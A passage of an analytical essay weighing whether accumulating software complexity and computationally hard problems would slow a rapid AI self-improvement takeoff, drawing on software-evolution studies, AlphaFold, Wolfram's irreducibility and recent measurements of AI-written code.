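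The programs also showed how modular design contains change. For every change to a function's interface, the part that other code relies on, there were about 15 to 30 changes to the inside of a function. A change that leaves the interface the same need not affect other code, but it can if that code depends on an undocumented detail of how the function behaves. A count of interface changes would miss such unintended interactions.

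The premise is too strong if it applies to every round, because a round of self-improvement could consist of simplifying the system. Lehman's law makes an exception for work that reduces disorder. Neamtiu and colleagues found that programmers rarely do such work for its own sake, and that complexity mostly falls as a by-product of large redesigns. But human programmers are scarce and usually have new features to deliver, so an AI developer with plenty of cheap labour might simplify more often.

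### Whether complexity outgrows the ability to manage it

The third premise, that complexity makes the next improvement harder, is much more plausible. OS/360 and Sculley and colleagues' examples support it. The argument depends most on the fourth premise, that the extra work grows faster than the system's ability to do it.

The constant work rate on OS/360 is good evidence for this, because extra staff and better tools didn't raise it. But a constant rate doesn't seem to be a general rule. None of the nine open-source programs had one, which Neamtiu and colleagues attribute to the growing number of developers on such projects. They also report Godfrey and Tu's study of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Between 1994 and 2000, the kernel grew from about 200,000 lines of code to more than two million. Its size rose with the square of time, so its growth was speeding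 up.

Linux suggests that a project can keep advancing despite its growing complexity if its workforce grows too. Unlike OS/360, an AI in a closed loop of self-improvement would help write its next version, so the project's workforce would grow as the AI improved.

On the other hand, seven of the nine open-source programs grew more slowly as they aged. Bash's total growth was roughly proportional to its age raised to the power 0.37, so a tenfold increase in age multiplied that growth by only about 2.3. Complexity may be the cause, but a program may also grow slowly because it already does what its users want. Lines of code are also a poor measure of capability, since a better algorithm can be shorter than the one it replaces. None of these studies measures how complexity rises with capability, which the growth model depends on.

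A more general argument for the fourth premise comes from history. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding officials, specialists and layers of administration. The early additions bring large benefits, but later ones bring less and still take resources to maintain, until the society gets so little from further complexity that it becomes vulnerable to collapse.

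Tainter's complexity is mostly intended, since people add each office to deal with a particular problem. But the burden of upkeep carries over to AI development. If upkeep came to absorb 90% of an AI developer's research effort, but automation had meanwhile made that effort a thousand times as large, the developer would still have a hundred times its original effort for new work. Upkeep could stop a hard takeoff only if its share of the effort kept rising towards 100% before the developer reached superintelligence.

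*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a 2023 essay, comes close to stating the complexity objection for AI. It argues that as a system grows more complex and finely tuned, each change takes more effort and achieves less. New improvements also tend to interfere with existing ones, so developers must retune the system around them. But its main evidence is the rising cost of progress in computer chips, which could equally reflect good ideas becoming harder to find. The essay is also less certain than its title suggests, allowing that AI at a significantly superhuman level might improve rapidly within months or years.

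### Whether a system can shed its past

The objection would be much weaker if a system could remove unintended complexity with little effort, whether by refactoring its code, rewriting it from scratch, or training a new model.

Refactoring clearly works to some extent. Several OS/360 releases consisted mainly of corrections, restructuring and rewriting. They added little, and some may even have shrunk the system. These releases took time that could have gone into new capability, but growth resumed afterwards. If an AI worked the same way, its progress would come in bursts with pauses for cleaning up, and the objection would depend on how quickly the pauses lengthened.

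Rewriting is more drastic. Sculley and colleagues discuss "pipeline jungles", which are tangled collections of steps that prepare data for machine learning. They think scrapping and redesigning one takes major effort but can greatly reduce the effort needed later and speed up further development. AI that writes code could make the redesign take much less effort.

A rewrite cannot remove the essential complexity of the task or any unforeseen interactions that follow from it. Brooks also pointed out that much of a program's complexity comes from having to fit other systems, whose designers made arbitrary choices, and that redesigning the program alone cannot remove this complexity. A self-improving AI would have this problem with hardware, outside data sources and other companies' software, though perhaps less with tools it had built for itself.

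Developers can replace a neural network by training a new one from random starting values, an option they lack with ordinary software. The new network inherits none of the old one's tangled connections. To get a better network, developers don't have to work out which of the old connections were useful, because training finds new ones.

But this takes time, and at the current pace of training, a six-month takeoff allows at most two fresh starts. Developers could move faster by repeatedly modifying the same model, but each modification would have to fit what earlier ones had left behind. So, at least with today's methods, the fastest route to self-improvement also removes the least complexity. The objection is strongest against a takeoff that lasts days or weeks, and weaker if the takeoff lasts many months or training becomes much faster.

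A new network also doesn't remove all the complexity in the data and software around it. Sculley and colleagues suggest that in a mature system, as little as 5% of the code may do machine learning, while the rest connects general-purpose packages to the data and to each other. Developers sometimes train new models on the output of older ones, so a flaw in one generation can reach the next even though the two networks share no connections. An AI developer would have to maintain the data and the surrounding software as carefully as the model.

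### Understanding a system and changing it

A system can be hard to understand but easy to improve, or the other way round. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. An engineer may understand exactly how a program stores dates and still need months to change the format, because hundreds of other programs rely on it.

How hard a program is to understand depends partly on who is reading it. *Law of increasing complexity*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Washington, makes this point about novices and experts who maintain the same program. An AI that could keep millions of lines of code in mind at once would find many programs simpler than people do. It would still have to deal with the dependencies, because understanding why a change breaks ten other components doesn't stop the change from breaking them.

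The complexity brake is the slowing of progress in understanding as research needs ever more specialised knowledge. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) applied it to research on the brain. They were responding to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass human intelligence by about 2045. They thought it would take far longer, because faster hardware wasn't enough and the necessary software would require a deep scientific understanding of cognition.

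AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out their reasoning in more detail. It describes three ways to get the software, which are to understand the brain scientifically, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. The first would be too slow because of the complexity brake. The second would require knowing how the scanned parts behave, as well as having good scans. The third looked remote because AI research was far from the goal and did not seem to be speeding up. AI Impacts thought their article gave too little evidence to establish that progress would be this slow.

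Critics immediately disputed the requirement for understanding. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. In his reply, which *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes at length, Kurzweil argued that the human brain has around 100 trillion connections, but the genome contains only tens of millions of bytes of information about its design. He argued that the rest must come from repeated patterns and from learning, and that an AI system can learn too.

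This is a good argument that the recipe for an intelligent system can be much simpler than the finished system, and it undermines the idea that researchers must describe every part of the system before building it. It doesn't show that the recipe is easy to find, since a short program can take a very long time to discover.

A system can improve itself without understanding itself if it can generate changes, test them and keep the ones that work. Training a neural network already works roughly like this. Yudkowsky preferred a seed AI that would understand its own design, but improvement in general doesn't require that.

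Improvement by trial and error uses computing power on every trial, and a system that doesn't understand itself may need many more trials than one that does. Tests can also miss side effects. As Belady and Lehman noted about OS/360, testing can reveal faults but can't prove that there are none, and releases to users regularly exposed new ones. A self-improving system that relied on tests might get steadily better at whatever the tests measured while faults accumulated elsewhere. Better understanding would reduce these problems, so the lack of it can slow self-improvement without preventing it.

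### The test that history gave Allen and Greaves

Developers built capable language models without the scientific breakthrough that Allen and Greaves thought necessary. The developers had no deep theory of human cognition. They trained large neural networks to predict text, trained them further on specific kinds of tasks, and kept the methods that worked.

This refutes the claim that capable, general AI software must wait for a science of the mind. It is also strong evidence against their pessimism about building such software from scratch, which turned out to be the fastest of the three routes. Kurzweil understood this better in 2011, when he observed that much of AI had progressed without much insight into how the brain performs similar functions, although he still looked to detailed brain research for better methods.

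Allen and Greaves were writing about the software for a singularity, and no existing system greatly exceeds people in nearly all cognitive work. So one could still argue that the remaining progress requires a theory of cognition, even though earlier progress didn't. But anyone who argues this has to explain why methods that have worked for so long without a theory would stop working.

The complexity brake may still be a fair description of neuroscience, because the success of language models doesn't show that the brain has become easier to understand. Allen and Greaves also wrote that major conceptual breakthroughs don't arrive when people predict them. The rise of language models fits that remark quite well, even though it contradicted their forecast.

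The complexity brake could also slow the study of trained networks. Nobody writes their connections by hand, so researchers have to investigate them after training, much as they would a natural system. If trial and error stops producing gains and further progress depends on understanding how these networks work, that understanding might come as slowly as Allen and Greaves expected for the brain. An AI studying itself would then face the same difficulty, though it would have far more researchers and could copy, pause and take apart its subject.

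The failure of their prediction only slightly weakens the complexity objection, which is about how hard it is to change a system, not whether people must understand it first. People have created language models, which are very complicated, without understanding them. But this doesn't show that such a system can go through many rapid rounds of modification without becoming harder to improve.

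## Problems that stay hard for any designer

Rewriting a system or training a new one can remove some of its unintended complexity, but it doesn't make the problem the system has to solve any easier. For example, finding the shortest route through a hundred cities is just as hard for a designer whose own code is tidy.

### How work grows with the size of a problem

Sorting is computationally easy, since a list twice as long takes only slightly more than twice the work. Searching through every combination of n items is much harder, because there are 2^n combinations and each extra item doubles the work.

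Faster machines help a lot with the first kind of problem but very little with the second. Suppose a computer can solve problems up to size 50 in the time available, and we replace it with one a thousand times as fast.

| How the work grows | Largest problem the new machine can manage |
|---|---|
| n | 50,000 |
| n² | about 1,580 |
| n³ | 500 |
| 2^n | 60 |

The last row gains only ten because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. A machine a million times as fast as the original would reach 70.

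The standard example of a hard problem is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Twenty cities allow about 60 million billion trips. Good algorithms don't check them all, but nobody has found one guaranteed to solve every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of cities. The problem is "NP-hard", which means such an algorithm would also give fast solutions to every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists think no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it.

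### Naam's argument from bad scaling

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam used this kind of scaling to argue against a hard takeoff. He said that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger, and gave examples from chemistry and biology, including protein folding. Computing power per dollar had grown trillions of times since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, but the field's problems were still hard. Exact calculations are infeasible for more than a few electrons, and even the fastest and least accurate approximations require work that grows as N².

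He then supposed that designing intelligence is an N² problem too. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself, because the square root of 2 is about 1.41. The successor has only a 1.41-fold advantage, so it could improve on itself by about 19%, and the next one by about 9%. These gains multiply to a limit of 2, so the AI's intelligence would never more than double.

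This ceiling comes from giving every generation the same amount of time. Under N² scaling, a mind twice as intelligent takes four times the work to design, and the AI that designs it is twice as capable as the last designer. So each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and intelligence rises by a constant amount per month, as in Benthall's case. If the first doubling takes a day, ten doublings take almost three years, but if it takes an hour, they take about six weeks.

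The ceiling in Naam's example is also rather high. His AI begins at twice the intelligence of its entire team and ends at four times, which might well count as superintelligence, if such multiples are meaningful. He makes a better argument than this arithmetic when he adds that the first AI smarter than a human would come nowhere near the combined intelligence of everyone who contributed to it.

The bigger weakness is the N² itself. It describes how the computation needed to simulate a molecule grows, and Naam gave no reason why designing minds should follow the same rule. His other example, Intel, points to a different rule. He noted that Intel's chips helped to drive Moore's law and that the doubling time stayed roughly constant. Under N² scaling, the doubling time could stay constant only if the workforce grew, and a self-improving AI would have a growing workforce too.

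### Gwern's replies

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, filled in the steps that the argument needs if it is to show that AI will have only small effects. In shortened form, they are:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to hard complexity classes.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. So the best agent will solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
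4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.

Gwern considers every one of these questionable or false.

Gwern objects to the first that many hardness results are about the worst case. They show that some instances will be too hard for an algorithm, but provide little information about the instances people care about. Programs have found the shortest tour for travelling salesman problems of up to 85,900 cities, and delivery companies routinely use such methods to plan their routes.

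An agent can also settle for a nearly optimal answer. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Eliminating the last fraction of a percent can take a vast amount of computing, and few users need that precision. Another option is to change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot with poor vision can work well if somebody puts barcodes on the floor.

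The reply to the third premise is that constant factors matter. Complexity theory deliberately ignores them, so two agents can face the same growth curve while one is a thousand times as fast. Better code and specialised chips can produce gains of that size, and a powerful agent can buy more computers. But as the table shows, how much a speed-up helps depends on the problem. A thousandfold speed-up makes the manageable size ten times as large when work grows as n³, but adds only ten to it when work grows as 2^n. For the exponential problems, Gwern's argument has to rely on approximation or on typical cases being easy.

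The reply to the fourth and fifth premises is that small advantages can decide a contest, and can build up. Gwern compares the chess champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating, about 2882, with a 2016 chess program rated 3358. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94%. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. Chess and Go are computationally hard, but programs still beat the human champions, who faced the same difficulty with worse methods.

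This reply shows that an AI could beat people without being enormously better at any single task. It is less relevant to a hard takeoff, because designing a better AI isn't a match against an opponent, and an edge of a few percent in research skill may bring the next model forward by only a few days.

Gwern's comparison of animal brains is more relevant. A cat has about 760 million neurons and a human about 86 billion, 113 times as many. The returns on each added neuron probably fell along the way, yet humans ended up with abilities that no cat has. Diminishing returns are therefore compatible with a very large gap at the end. (Evolution took millions of years to open that gap, so the example tells us nothing about speed.)

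### What AlphaFold did to the example

Protein folding has since become the best test of Naam's argument. A protein is a chain of amino acids whose function depends on the three-dimensional shape it folds into. In a follow-up post that Gwern quotes, Naam called some important cases of folding exponentially difficult. Working out one shape in the laboratory could take months or years.

In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) described a neural network from the AI company DeepMind that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. They agreed that simulating the physics was computationally intractable, so their system mostly avoids this. It learned from the roughly 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had already determined, and it compares each new protein with its evolutionary relatives. As *Starting at Go* explains, amino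 acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, even if they are far apart on the chain. Pairs that change together are therefore strong clues to the shape.

In a blind competition in 2020, the system's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who were among the competition's assessors, reported in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that many of the predictions were essentially indistinguishable from experimental results.

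If some imaginable proteins are exponentially hard to fold on a computer, AlphaFold didn't change that. But cells need proteins that fold reliably, so natural selection has probably removed most of the hard cases, and biologists can use a prediction that is off by the width of an atom. Two of Gwern's replies to Naam, about typical cases and approximation, therefore turned out to be correct for protein folding, Naam's own example.

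AlphaFold's success has limits that matter for what an AI could do quickly. Jumper and colleagues claimed to have solved only the part of the folding problem that concerns a protein's final structure. *FoldPAthreader*, which presents a method for predicting folding pathways, points out that AlphaFold doesn't show how a protein reaches that structure. AlphaFold also tends to give one stable shape for proteins that have several. According to the review *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, it accurately predicts the closed form of the enzyme adenylate kinase but misses the open form, which the enzyme also needs to work.

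A harder test used 92 proteins that switch between two distinct folds. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* reports that more than 280,000 predictions, made with several versions of the system and sampling methods, captured the switch in 32 of the proteins. The methods succeeded with one of seven such proteins outside the training set. Seven is a small sample, and *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* reports that a different AlphaFold-based method has since predicted both forms of another protein, human interleukin 16. Still, the system does best where experimenters have already supplied many examples.

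AlphaFold is weaker evidence for a rapid takeoff than it first appears. It replaced years of laboratory work per protein, but its training data took decades of laboratory work to produce. In a field without such data, an AI would have to produce it before it could do the same.

Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* (2025) similarly argues that in physics and chemistry, prediction from first principles is hard but "prediction becomes efficient after learning from data". Nobody yet understands the electronic structure of FeMoco, the molecule that bacteria use to capture nitrogen from the air. The essay suggests that the main obstacle for AI may be a shortage of training data, and that quantum computers may be the only practical way to produce enough.

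It also describes a case in which data might not help. A quantum system might have many independent settings and a measurable property that a quantum computer can work out efficiently. If an ordinary computer can't work out this property for typical, randomly chosen settings, then perhaps no AI on ordinary computers can learn to predict it, however many examples it sees. Google has demonstrated one such property on a quantum device, but no one knows how common such properties are in nature. An AI could avoid this limit by using a quantum computer, as people would.

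### Processes without a shortcut

A process can also be hard to predict even when each step is trivial. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only general way to find out what it will do is to go through its steps.

Wolfram's favourite example is rule 30. It starts with a row of black and white cells, and each new row is determined by the one above. A cell becomes black if the cell above and to its left is black and the cells directly above and above to the right are both white. It also becomes black if the cell above and to its left is white and at least one of the other two is black. Otherwise it is white. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces a pattern that looks largely random, and Wolfram knows of no formula that gives a distant row without computing the rows in between.

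An irreducible computation can still be feasible. Any laptop can fill in all million cells in the first thousand rows of rule 30 almost at once. But no designer, however intelligent, can skip ahead to a later row without computing the rows before it.

Wolfram tested whether a neural network could find shortcuts in a similar system. He trained one with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples, each 64 cells wide, and asked it to continue patterns it hadn't seen. It got the simple parts right. In the complicated parts, it was often roughly right but wrong in the details, and small errors made everything after them worse. The network was tiny by current standards, and Wolfram admits that further training might have brought more sudden improvements. The experiment illustrates his claim but does little to establish it. The claim rests on an unproven hypothesis he calls the Principle of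 Computational Equivalence, which holds that the computations in nature, brains and AI systems are at most equally sophisticated.

According to Wolfram, science is possible because irreducible systems always contain "pockets of computational reducibility", regularities that allow a shortcut for some questions. AlphaFold appears to have found a large one. Wolfram suggests in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that a larger mind could grasp more of these pockets and so model the world more precisely, though it could never remove irreducibility altogether. That leaves a great deal of room for intelligence above the human level. Nobody, including Wolfram, has an estimate of how many useful pockets people have missed.

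### Many optimisers or one superintelligence

A 2026 essay on LessWrong, *The Anti-Singularity*, draws a much stronger conclusion. It begins with a program for playing the video game Doom, which the language model GPT-5.4 wrote as a collection of rules of thumb. The essay suggests that intelligence may never be anything more than such a collection. Its two examples are rule 30 and biology, where billions of years of tinkering have left systems that researchers work out mostly by trial and error. In a world like that, there would be no general intelligence and no single superintelligence, only a "diverse garden" of AIs, each adapted to its own surroundings and tended by people.

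The essay argues that even if trial and error is the best anybody can do, a machine that tries millions of possibilities while a human tries one will be "exceedingly powerful". It also considers a good singularity more likely than a world limited to trial and error.

Several commenters accepted the premise about biology and asked why the rest should follow. Humans are a single species and do both biology and discrete mathematics. If the best way to make progress is to build many narrow optimisers, an AI could build them, decide which to use where, and replace the ones that fail. An AI wrote the Doom program, for example. One commenter concluded that such a world "just gets us to the same place slower".

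In reply, a defender of the essay argued that a managing AI would have all the faults of a bureaucracy, including confusion, errors and conflicting goals at different levels, and that a swarm of simple agents trading information through markets would do better. This may be true, but it is a claim about organisation that doesn't follow from irreducibility. It also gives people no special role in managing AI, because a human manager has the same faults and works more slowly.

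The commenters have the stronger argument. A manager and the optimisers it creates would be one system by any ordinary standard, and that system could be a superintelligence even if none of its parts was general. A hard takeoff doesn't require a simple theory of intelligence, though the essay may be right that none exists.

### What hardness limits

Irreducibility limits prediction, including an AI's predictions about its own successors. If nobody can work out in advance what a modified system will do, the AI has to run it to find out. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, disagreed with Naam about much else but rejected a hard takeoff partly for this reason. He imagined an AI testing 1,000 possible improvements, each of which needs 12 hours of training and testing. Run one after another, the tests would take 1.4 years. He assumed that the first such AI would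 fill 10,000 computers, so it couldn't run many tests at once. If it could run 100 at a time, the same tests would take five days. The AI would always need to test its changes, but how long that takes depends on how much hardware is available and how small a test can be.

Hardness also makes one-step solutions to biological problems unlikely. Suppose finding a drug takes ten month-long experiments, each of which depends on the result of the one before. However much an AI thought between experiments, it could not finish in a week. Better guesses might reduce the ten experiments to five, and the AI could pursue a thousand drugs at once, but each drug would still take months. A superintelligence might therefore work on a disease for years before curing it.

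None of this stops an AI from thinking faster than people, running in more copies, or being much better than they are. People face the same hard problems with slower brains and can't copy themselves. In the passage Gwern quotes, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson observes that machines wouldn't need to solve NP-hard problems in general to defeat humanity, but would only need better rules of thumb than the imperfect ones evolution gave us.

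A hard problem counts against a hard takeoff only if the problem is AI research itself, somewhere between the human level and superintelligence. We can't infer how steeply the work of improving AI software rises from the difficulty of folding proteins or computing rule 30. The estimates of β are uncertain, but they address that question directly. Much of AI research also needs only approximate improvements, which are often far easier to find than perfect ones.

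## What happens to software that AI systems write and extend

An approximate improvement may be easy to find, but unintended complexity builds up when someone fits it into an existing program. The measurements from OS/360, Linux and Bash cover code written by human programmers. AI systems now write most of the new code at some companies, so researchers can check whether that code becomes tangled in the same way and whether the tangles slow later work.

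### Projects that adopted AI coding tools

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with 1,380 similar projects that showed no sign of using it, and compared how the two groups changed over the same months. This "difference-in-differences" design cancels out anything that affects both groups alike, such as a holiday, but it can't rule out that the projects changed in some other way when they adopted Cursor.

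Developers added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by 30% on average and code complexity rose by about 42%, and both increases lasted. Complexity here is a score, added up over the whole project, for how hard the code is to follow, for example because conditions sit inside other conditions. The 42% figure comes from the paper's table of results, while its discussion section gives 25%.

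Much of the increase came from growth, because AI assistance led to a lot more code and longer programs have more to follow. When the researchers used a second model that allowed for each project's size and recent history, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9%.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) later used nearly the same method to study agents that work more independently and submit whole sets of changes for approval. Most of the projects adopted these agents in the spring and summer of 2025. In 401 projects where the agent was the first visible AI tool, developers added 77% more lines on average, and the gain was still large six months later. In 117 projects that already used an AI editor, output hardly changed at first and had fallen below the expected level by the sixth month.

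Complexity rose by 35% in the first group and 43% in the second. Warnings rose by almost a fifth, though in the smaller group this could be due to chance. But in the projects that already had an AI editor, complexity was unusually high as early as two months before they adopted the agent, so the agent can't have caused all of it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the design.

The first group fits the complexity objection poorly, because its developers kept adding lines faster than before for at least half a year even though the code became much more complex. The second group fits the objection better, but its projects were also more popular and busier, and the agents' changes may have been delayed because people had to check them.

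### How much complexity slows later work

In the growth model, δ is the percentage by which output falls when complexity rises by 1%. The Cursor researchers estimated a very similar quantity by comparing each project's complexity in one month with the lines its developers added in the next, holding the project's size and several other factors constant.

The paper's text and table give different sizes for this effect. According to the text, doubling complexity cuts the lines added by 64.5%. The table gives a coefficient of −0.718 on a logarithmic scale, so a doubling multiplies the lines added by 2^(−0.718), or about 0.61, which is a cut of 39%.

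The smaller figure is probably right, because it fits another of their calculations. They estimate that Cursor alone raises output to about 2.84 times its former level, and that complexity would have to increase by roughly three times its original level to cancel this gain. With the coefficient from the table, the gain is cancelled when complexity reaches 4.3 times its original level, an increase of 3.3 times that level. If each doubling cut output by 64.5%, a single doubling would cancel the gain.

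So δ is about 0.7, which is also the value in the growth model's table. This somewhat supports the third premise of the complexity objection, that complexity makes the next improvement harder, but it doesn't measure what happens in a self-improving AI. The sample includes projects that never adopted Cursor, so the estimate largely describes how people cope with complicated code. It also counts lines added, and a developer who adds fewer lines may be making better changes.

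The same equation has a positive coefficient of about 0.87 for project size. If that is also on a logarithmic scale, as seems likely, a project that doubled in both size and complexity would add about 11% more code each month than before. This may only mean that large projects attract more work. But it suggests that the damage comes from complexity that grows faster than the program, so anyone making the complexity objection needs to show that self-improvement makes complexity grow that way.

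Complexity also can't explain why Cursor's benefit disappeared so quickly. By the same estimate, a 42% rise in complexity cuts output by about 22%, far too little to cancel a near tripling. The researchers suggest that many developers were excited by the tool, then became frustrated and stopped using it. Developers still gained speed in months when they were editing their Cursor settings.

That frustration was with the AI tools of 2024 and early 2025, and the data end in August 2025, so the study is best read as history. Its findings about δ may hold longer than its findings about Cursor, since the difficulty of changing complicated code doesn't depend on any one tool. But a better AI might handle complexity more easily, which would lower δ.

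### Agents that extend their own code

In real projects, people and AI systems work on the same code, so their effects are hard to separate. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents working without people. It has 36 programming problems, divided into 196 steps called checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of each problem, an agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it gets a new requirement and has to extend its own program without any record of its earlier reasoning.

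In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version only has to handle Python, but later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. An agent that built its first version around Python has to undo much of that work at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. The instructions specify only the program's external behavior, so the agent makes all the design decisions and must build on them at later checkpoints.

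No agent solved any of the 36 problems from start to finish. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints. This is a strict standard, because each checkpoint repeats the tests from all earlier ones, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. If we count only the new tests at each checkpoint, it passed 28.1%, and if we count only the main functions described in the instructions, it passed 66.8%.

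Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. One of their measures, structural erosion, shows how far complexity has piled up in a few overgrown functions. Each function gets a weight:

weight = number of independent paths × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, which weighs 200, and ten functions that each have 4 paths and 25 lines and weigh 20. Its erosion is 200 out of 400, or 50%. The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or long-winded.

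Erosion increased during 77% of the attempts, and verbosity during 75.5%. The average program started with 3.6 highly complex functions and ended with 23.7. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding special cases to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240. The cost of each checkpoint more than doubled from start to end, and the pass rate on the main functions fell from 65% to 36%.

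This looks like a small-scale version of the complexity objection, since the agent's own changes accumulate while its progress gets slower and more expensive. But the later checkpoints may also be harder in themselves. The test never gives an agent a clean program halfway through, because it is designed to make the agent build on its earlier choices. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the decline comes from bad code and how much from harder tasks.

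In an experiment with the models' instructions, Orlanski and colleagues gave three models a list of bad habits to avoid, such as over-engineering and long-winded code.

| Model | Instructions | Passed all tests | Passed new tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | standard | 11.2% | 26.0% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | avoid bad habits | 11.2% | 23.5% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
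| GPT 5.4 | standard | 10.7% | 23.5% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.4 | avoid bad habits | 9.2% | 25.5% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT 5.5 | standard | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.5 | avoid bad habits | 9.2% | 24.0% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The code was much tidier from the beginning, but it generally kept getting worse from one checkpoint to the next. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code was better at the end than at the start.

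The tidier programs were no easier to extend. GPT 5.5 more than halved its erosion but passed all the tests at about 18 checkpoints instead of 29. If tangled code were the main reason for the failures, its results should have improved. The extra instructions may have distracted the model from the task, or three to eight checkpoints may be too few for good design to help. Erosion and verbosity also may not measure the complexity that matters most, such as one part of a program relying on an undocumented detail of another.

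Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' programs with 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' code was twice as eroded on average, and its erosion grew about five times as fast per step. The second comparison is rough, because a step in a human project was one of up to 30 changes sampled from its history, while a step for an agent was a whole new feature in a young program. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human projects.

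Better models don't automatically write tidier code. OpenAI's models improved steadily, with average erosion falling from 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT 5.5. But average erosion rose from 0.70 to 0.76 over three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 4.7. As of May 2026, the results included no later models from either series.

None of the problems gave an agent a turn just for cleaning up. So the test is good evidence that agents usually add complexity when told only to add features, which is a weaker claim than the second premise of the complexity objection. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan a larger comparison in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*. They intend to have agents redo fixes that people made before 2021 and to track the technical debt from release to release, but they have no results yet.

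### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence against a quick slowdown comes from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that have been accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

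The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers who had submitted about 21 pull requests a month now submitted 44, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise would have happened anyway or came from changes across the whole company. When He and colleagues compared each developer only with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate was that AI increased pull requests by 46%. Two stricter methods gave smaller, less certain estimates of roughly 14% and 18%, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

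Unlike the gain from Cursor, this one grew. By one estimate, developers produced 1.5 times as much after three months with the tools and twice as much after nine. During the same period, AI went from writing almost none of the pull requests to writing about 90%. If AI-written code had quickly made further work harder, we would expect the gain to shrink. But better models also came out during this time, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the models' effect from that of practice. Complexity may have been slowing the work while better tools more than made up for it. That would still count against the fourth premise of the complexity objection, which requires the extra work to grow faster than the ability to do it.

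The engineers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of pull requests that fixed bugs or added features rose faster than the total number.

The quality of the code is harder to judge. The share of pull requests that the company accepted fell from 91% to 85%, while the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage, because they didn't measure complexity and a design that makes next year's changes harder wouldn't show up within two weeks. They cite one controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending other people's code when it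 had been written with AI.

In code repositories that the company had created since 2022, AI raised output by 44%. In older ones it raised output by only 12%, which could be chance. We would expect this difference if the complexity objection is right, because older code has had more time to accumulate unplanned dependencies. But the newer repositories also use more modern languages and tools, which may suit AI better for other reasons. He and colleagues point out that the same pattern fits an earlier trial, in which experienced developers working on mature open-source projects were 19% slower with AI.

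Reviewers also couldn't keep up with the added work. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated tools took over much of the reviewing.

Something similar may be happening at the companies that build AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers, and reports less human review where there are more signs of automation. At the end of the period studied, about 17% of pull requests showed traceable use of AI. People reviewed these less often than the rest, typically by about eight percentage points, but the gap disappears if each contributor counts equally. Some of the change may therefore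 come from a few very productive users of AI. Unintended complexity can build up unnoticed when nobody reads the code, but whether it builds up faster depends on how good the automated reviewers are.

The study by He and colleagues also didn't measure how much the code added in pull requests accomplishes. Bug fixes increased faster than new features, but the data don't show whether they repaired old faults or faults in new AI-written code. If many repaired faults in the new code, the company made less progress than the number of pull requests suggests.

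### Replacing half a million lines

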